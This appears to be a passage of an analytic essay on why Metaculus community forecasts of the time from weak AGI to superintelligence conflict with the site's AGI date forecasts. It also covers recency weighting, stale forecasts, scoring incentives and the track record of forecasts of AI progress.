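A crowd's forecasts can be inconsistent with each other even if no forecaster has made a mistake. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example with three judges and three events: *p*, *q*, and both together. Each judge is coherent but gives probabilities for only two of the events.

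| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *p* | 75% | 60% | – | about 67% |
| *q* | 20% | – | 0% | 10% |
| *p* and *q* | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |

On average, the judges give *q* a 10% chance and *p* and *q* together a 20% chance, which is impossible. This happens because Bob, who thinks both events are fairly likely, gave no forecast for *q*. Predd and colleagues note that simple averages stay coherent if every judge is coherent and answers every question.

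In the newest Metaculus snapshot, about 1,800 people forecast the date of weak AGI and about 1,900 the date of strong AGI, but only 357 forecast the interval to superintelligent AI. So at most a fifth of the weak AGI forecasters also forecast the interval. People who seek out a question about superintelligence may well take a fast takeoff more seriously than other forecasters. They may also expect strong AGI earlier, in which case their short intervals would fit their own dates but not the crowd's.

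Metaculus's weighting can cause a clash even if the same people answer both questions, because newer forecasts count for more and people may answer in a different order. Suppose there are only two forecasters:

- Ann gives strong AGI a 20% chance by 2030, and superintelligence a 10% chance.
- Bob gives strong AGI an 80% chance by 2030, and superintelligence a 70% chance.

With two forecasters, the newer forecast gets about 60% of the weight. If Ann answers last on strong AGI and Bob answers last on superintelligence, the combined forecasts are 44% for strong AGI and 46% for superintelligence. The combined forecasts wrongly make superintelligence more likely than strong AGI, even though Ann and Bob each put the two events in the right order.

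Larger crowds don't remove this effect. The newest 42 of the 1,800 forecasts for weak AGI carry about 40% of the weight, nearly as much as the newest 19 carry on the interval question. Comparing the two questions therefore largely means comparing the few dozen people who recently updated one with the couple of dozen who recently updated the other.

These effects can explain errors of a few points, such as the one on the oracle question. They less convincingly explain a gap as large as the one in the winter of 2022-23, if the ten months referred to superintelligent AI. The two groups would have to hold very different views about AI to produce a gap that large.

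### Old forecasts

Several people replying to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* blamed forecasters' habits, and one noted that it is hard to keep every forecast up to date. Metaculus automatically withdraws old forecasts, but this does little to help on questions that stay open for many decades. According to Metaculus, the oracle question opened in May 2020 and closes in January 2200, so by default a forecast from its first day would stand until 2038.

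Old forecasts matter far more on the oracle question than on the question about superintelligent AI, because the oracle question gained only nine forecasters between late 2024 and October 2025, while the other gained 49. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated, their forecasts would have had about 73% of the weight on the oracle question in October 2025, but about 23% on the other.

Forecasts that nobody updated could explain why the oracle's median didn't fall along with the median for superintelligent AI, but not why the oracle's upper quartile rose. Between late 2024 and March 2026, that quartile rose by 54 months while the upper quartile for superintelligent AI fell by 18, so three quarters of the reversal came from the oracle question. Only new or updated forecasts could have raised the oracle's upper quartile.

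Old forecasts of the AGI dates probably make the test look tighter than it should. Someone who predicted in 2023 that weak AGI would come in 2025 and never updated the forecast still adds a little probability to dates that have passed, which makes an early superintelligence look more likely. Removing such forecasts could lower the estimated chance of superintelligence by November 2030 by up to six percentage points, as the calculation without the first quarter showed.

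### Do forecasters start the clock at weak AGI?

A simpler explanation is that many forecasters start the interval at a more capable system than weak AGI. "AGI" suggests a system that can do most human work, and a forecaster who skims the question might picture that instead of a system that passes four modest tests. If the interval started at strong AGI, the forecasts wouldn't conflict, because superintelligence would come after strong AGI by definition. Even the medians from the winter of 2022-23 would fit together, with strong AGI in 2038 and superintelligence ten months later.

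The history of the forecasts gives this some support. If forecasters carefully measured the interval from weak AGI and knew that superintelligence must come after strong AGI, they should lengthen the interval when the expected gap between weak and strong AGI grows. The table compares the interval with this gap, roughly measured as the difference between the medians.

| Snapshot | From weak to strong AGI | From weak AGI to superintelligent AI |
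| --- | --- | --- |
| About the start of 2024 | 57 months | 25.8 months |
| November 2024 | 51 months | 42.2 months |
| October 2025 | 68 months | 32.8 months |
| July to October 2026 | 38 months | 28.1 months |

The two columns show no clear relationship. The interval was almost at its shortest when the distance to strong AGI was shortest, but it was shorter still when the distance was 57 months. Four snapshots are weak evidence, and the same pattern would appear if the forecasters on the interval question knew what weak AGI meant but never looked at the strong AGI question.

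If forecasters do have strong AGI in mind, the interval should start from the median date for strong AGI. Adding 28.1 months to that date gives March 2033 instead of January 2030, and the true median would be later still because of the long tails. The published interval would then be an estimate of the time between two very advanced systems, and the time from weak AGI to superintelligence would be much longer than 28 months.

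Forecasters are more consistent when the relationship between two questions is obvious from their titles. In the newest snapshot, Metaculus shows a 0.5% chance of human mind uploading before AGI and a 4.5% chance that it will have happened by five years after AGI, so the later date correctly has the higher probability. A for-profit company has an 87% chance of developing the first AGI and a government project has an 11% chance, which leaves a sensible 2% for everyone else. Far fewer people answered these questions than the ones about AGI dates, so consistent forecasts don't require a large crowd. Checking the interval against the AGI dates, though, requires reading three sets of rules and combining two probability distributions.

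### What the robotics test can explain

Many people first explain the gap between the weak and strong AGI dates by pointing to the model Ferrari that a robot must assemble for strong AGI. Weak AGI needs no robot, so it could well arrive years earlier. The robot requirement also explains how an oracle could arrive before strong AGI.

The robotics test doesn't explain how superintelligent AI could arrive before strong AGI. Superintelligent AI needs even better physical skills, so slow progress in robotics should delay it at least as much. The test can make the forecasts conflict only if forecasters remember it on the strong AGI question but forget about sport, cooking and surgery on the interval question, which is quite possible.

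It isn't clear that forecasters think much about robots on the strong AGI question either. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page from February 2026 includes eight of its ten key factors, and none of the eight is about robotics. A Chinese war against Taiwan had 83 votes and strong regulation by the American government had 50. The others included a collapse in funding, permits for the power grid and longer chains of actions by AI agents.

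If forecasters on both questions ignored the physical tasks, strong AGI would be only slightly harder than weak AGI, so the forecasts should be easy to reconcile. The 38-month gap between the AGI medians suggests that at least some forecasters take the Ferrari assembly task seriously. The most likely explanation for the tight fit is therefore that different people answer the questions, that those on the date questions allow more time for robotics, and that some of those on the interval question measure from a later point than the rules specify.

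### Repairing the forecasts

Several standard methods make incoherent forecasts coherent. Predd and colleagues use a principle from earlier work by Osherson and Vardi, which is to choose the coherent set of probabilities closest to the original ones, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Osherson and Vardi found in experiments that this made panel members' real forecasts more accurate.

Applying this repair to the oracle clash of March 2026 gives both the oracle and superintelligent AI a 72.5% chance of arriving within 124 months, instead of 70% for the oracle and 75% for superintelligent AI. The two chances are equal because the repair changes the forecasts as little as possible. This leaves no chance that the oracle arrives within 124 months but superintelligent AI doesn't. Anyone who believes an oracle is easier to build would need to raise its chance above that of superintelligent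 AI.

The method requires specifying which events entail which. Suppose Metaculus specified that superintelligence entails strong AGI, but many forecasters were measuring from a later starting point or ignoring the physical tasks. The algorithm would then adjust forecasts of different things to fit each other, which would make them coherent but no more informative.

Metaculus could instead make the clashes easier to see by putting the dates for weak AGI, strong AGI and superintelligence in one question group. It already uses these groups to show related questions on one page so that people can keep their own forecasts consistent. A forecaster would see at once if they had dated superintelligence before strong AGI. Metaculus doesn't force the combined forecasts in a group to agree, and people can skip questions, but the group would still be a big improvement.

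Traders on a prediction market can profit from correcting inconsistent prices, as they partly did with Manifold's prices for a fast takeoff. Metaculus has no shares to buy or sell, so its users cannot profit this way, although one reply to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested that they had missed such an opportunity. A Metaculus forecaster who notices an inconsistency can enter a consistent forecast and hope for a better score, but this will hardly move the combined forecast on a question with 1,800 other forecasters.

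## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

Nobody can yet check the interval forecasts against an outcome. Both Metaculus interval questions start from the arrival of weak AGI, which Metaculus hasn't yet ruled has happened, and no interval question seems to have resolved on any platform. The best available evidence is how well people have predicted other AI progress, which they have usually underestimated.

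Forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. If Metaculus forecasters moved their dates for weak AGI, strong AGI and superintelligence ten years later, the forecasts would fit together about as well as they do now, but the old and new dates couldn't both be good predictions. A contradiction does prove that something is wrong with the forecasts, and people can find it before the outcome is known. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies consistency checks to AI systems' forecasts of stock returns several years ahead.

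### What Metaculus rewards in the meantime

According to Metaculus, the main interval question opened on 30 December 2021, closes on 1 January 2150 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200. It could resolve much sooner, but even then an excellent forecaster would gain very little.

Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole period from opening to scheduled close, and counts every day after an early resolution as zero. Its Baseline score is 0 for a flat curve and at most 183 for a perfect one. Somebody who joins in January 2027 and averages 100 points until the question resolves in January 2030 would end up with 2.3 points, because they held that score for three of the question's 128 years. The worst possible forecast over the same three years would lose them about 5 points.

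Without this rule, people could cheat by entering short intervals at first and longer ones later, because the question can resolve early only if the interval is short.

Accuracy medals take even longer. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, a question that resolves early still counts towards the period in which it was due to close, so Metaculus won't award an accuracy medal that includes this question until about 2150. But it awards medals for comments and question writing every year, and an author whose question attracts 200 forecasters a year gets credit for all 200 each time. For now, Metaculus' medals therefore reward writing popular questions about superintelligence more than forecasting it accurately.

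Early results would also be a poor way to identify good forecasters. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving to yes this week and otherwise resolving to no after five years. Somebody who predicted 99% on all ten looks perfect until the five years are up, because every question resolved before then resolved to yes. Similarly, people who expect a fast takeoff will be proved right soon after AGI if they are correct, while people who correctly expect a slow one may have to wait decades for confirmation.

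A worse problem is that forecasters can't be rewarded for a correct forecast if humanity dies out before it is scored. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the interval will be under a year, and thinks that humanity would die out in half of those cases but in only a tenth of the others. That leaves a 20% chance of a short interval that somebody can score and a 54% chance of a longer one. To maximise their expected score, the forecaster should enter 20/74, or 27%, instead of the 40% they believe. Larger prizes wouldn't remove this incentive, because they would also go unpaid if humanity died out.

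With so few points at stake, most people probably don't make this calculation. They may report what they think, but they also have little reason to spend much time working it out.

### What can 357 people show?

The interval question had 357 forecasters in the newest snapshot, compared with about 1,900 for strong AGI. This difference matters less because Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight. Under its formula, 357 forecasts average out individual errors about as well as 70 equally weighted ones, and 1,900 about as well as 170.

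A larger crowd reduces only the errors that people don't share. If individual guesses typically differ from the group's view by 60 months, the average of 70 guesses is off by about 7 months and the average of 170 by about 5. But if everyone misreads the question in a way that adds two years, both averages are two years too high.

According to Metaculus, Charles Dillon estimated from questions on the site that doubling the number of forecasters lowers the average Brier score by 0.012. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Going from 357 forecasters to 1,900 is about 2.4 doublings, which would lower the score by about 0.03. Dillon's estimate is only a rough guide here because it concerns yes-or-no questions that have resolved, but it suggests that having few forecasters is a minor reason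 to distrust the interval forecast.

### The record on AI progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those were about AI progress, three on benchmarks and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

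The four outcomes weren't independent, because better models improve results on all of them, so the record is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So they didn't underestimate AI just because they were sceptical of new technology in general.

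Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared what happened over 18 months with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and AI company leaders, and with Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

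The results of an AI Digest survey were more favourable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the survey's 421 participants came close when predicting results on several benchmarks a year ahead. They were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

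| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Scored by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40%, survey median | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd's own | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88%, survey median | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62%, survey median | 82% | Epoch AI |
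| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23%, Todd's own | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours, most forecasters | 3 hours by April 2026 | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion, survey median | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

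Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. But Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and an author with a different argument might have found more cases of hype. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Even in summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

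On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. By early December, people working with AI had solved several of the Millennium problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). When a good forecaster gives events a 5% chance, about one in twenty should happen, so this miss would prove little by itself. It is more worrying as part of a long series of misses in the same direction, especially since these forecasters were looking only a few months ahead.

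Forecasters haven't always erred in that direction. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and found that six milestones came earlier than they had predicted and six came later. When the survey was repeated in 2022, nine milestones came early and none came late. The researchers had put five of those nine four to ten years away, but ChatGPT reached them within three months.

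Metaculus also has a weaker record on AI than on other subjects. In data that Vasco Grilo collected, its forecasts on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points, compared with 1.25 points for all 1,373 questions. The AI questions may have been harder. Forecasters think the interval from AGI to superintelligence has a one-in-four chance of lasting almost ten years, but Metaculus has hardly any record of forecasting that far ahead. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions with Metaculus forecasts that could be scored from five years before the question resolved.

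Astral Codex Ten once suggested looking at the long-range forecasts of the Metaculus users who are most often right about the near future. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on resolved questions and how much danger they expected humanity to face by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Neither study tested beliefs about the time from AGI to superintelligence, but both suggest that a good short-term record won't settle the disagreement between people who expect eight months and those who expect ten years.

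### Which way would an error go?

Underestimating AI progress doesn't automatically make the interval forecast too long. Suppose a forecaster expects weak AGI in 10 months and superintelligence in 38, an interval of 28 months. Then several things could go wrong:

- If progress is half as fast again as expected throughout, the waits are about 7 and 25 months, and the interval is less than 19 months.
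- If both milestones come six months early, the interval is still 28 months.
- If only weak AGI comes six months early, the interval grows to 34 months.

Todd's errors were mostly of the first kind. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the faster trend. Todd also gave too little weight to further acceleration, which is the main reason to expect a short takeoff. People who make these mistakes about the years before AGI will probably also make them about the years after it, and so overestimate the time from AGI to superintelligence.

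Forecasters might expect physical skills too soon, as they sometimes have before. Metaculus's superintelligence has to be able to play football and perform surgery. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still couldn't when Alexander graded their forecasts. The forecasters who expected too much carbon capture also overestimated how quickly companies could build things. The record therefore suggests that forecasters expect too long a wait for AI that surpasses everyone intellectually, but it gives much less guidance about physical skills.

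Forecasters may also be choosing an interval partly because it sounds reasonable. Alexander discusses "Platt's Law", the observation that people always seem to put human-level AI about thirty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone in the researchers' surveys moved three years later, as if the researchers were partly choosing a reasonable-sounding distance from the present. This habit is easier to detect in forecasts of a date, which eventually passes, than in a forecast of "two to four years", which nothing contradicts until weak AGI arrives. Since 2022, the known Metaculus medians for superintelligent AI have all been between 25 and 48 months, which could reflect a stable judgement or this habit.

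### Can people forecast what follows from a condition?

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The interval question is partly conditional because it is about a world where weak AGI already exists. Being good at ordinary forecasting doesn't necessarily mean being good at conditional forecasting, at least for AI systems.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's main benchmark. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that this benchmark contains only yes-or-no questions, and that a system can score well by copying prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter,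 but both points apply here because a forecast of the time from AGI to superintelligence is a whole distribution, and there is no good market price to copy.

About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the institute also tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional was. Experts Alexander interviewed expected AI to improve gradually, but thought it was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters. The article gives no scores. Metaculus leaves bots out of its community prediction by default, so the result is mainly a reason to be cautious about asking a chatbot about takeoff.

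*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests long-range forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. An AI system reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, how many cities or how much money a player will have later. The researchers then let the game continue and score the forecasts. Averaged over nine models, the error on numerical questions was 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. In a related analysis, a model gave each result only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, but about half of the results at the longest ranges did. If people forecasting superintelligence are similarly overconfident, even the wide Metaculus range is too narrow. But Freeciv has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, and only ten people took part in the human pilot.

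### Early AGI as a sign and as a cause

People who want to slow down AI might ask whether delaying AGI would make the takeoff longer. They can't learn this from a conditional forecast, even a perfectly accurate one, because early AGI could be a sign of a short takeoff without causing it.

Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, AGI has an 80% chance of coming early, and superintelligence always follows one year later. If it is hard, AGI has a 20% chance of coming early, and superintelligence always follows six years later. An accurate forecaster would then expect an average interval of two years after an early AGI and five years after a late one. But a government that delayed AGI would not gain the three extra years, because the delay wouldn't make the research any harder. If computing hardware accumulated during the delay, the interval could get shorter.

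In October 2025, the 104 forecasters on a Metaculus question put the existential risk from AGI at 40% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2029, and at 29% if it arrived in the 2030s. This doesn't mean that a ban until 2030 would lower the risk by 11 percentage points. AGI might arrive later because governments had become more careful in general, and that care could be what lowers the risk.

Scoring a causal forecast requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Lee and colleagues can do this in Freeciv by copying a saved game, changing one thing, such as giving a player 500 gold, and playing on. Forecasters can't replay the real world from a point before AGI, so they can't score causal forecasts about AGI this way.

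Alexander describes a partial substitute, which is to make many conditional forecasts that hold other important facts constant. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. A forecaster could compare early and late AGI with the same amount of hardware, the same regulation and the same difficulty of research. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has tested how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important fact.

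### Why use them at all?

Anyone who plans for AGI has to assume something about what follows it. A legislator who expects to have time to amend a law after AGI arrives is also forecasting the time from AGI to superintelligence, but without a number. The Metaculus forecast is at least public and quantified, so others can find its mistakes, as someone did by comparing the interval with the forecast dates for AGI.

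Combining many people's forecasts also improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. It was no more accurate than a formula that continued existing trends, but such a formula can't be used for the period after AGI because there is no trend to continue.

Alexander argues for using poor forecasts mainly because people misuse ignorance. Someone who hears that nobody knows when AI will surpass humans may conclude that it must be far away or close, depending on what they already believed. The bias described above can be misused in the same way. Forecasters have underestimated AI, but this may not justify shortening the Metaculus interval, because some of them have read the same articles and may already have corrected for the bias.

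Anyone who still thinks 28 months is badly wrong can enter another forecast and explain it in the comments. Because the community prediction gives newer forecasts so much weight, a few people could improve or spoil it within a day, depending on how well informed they are.
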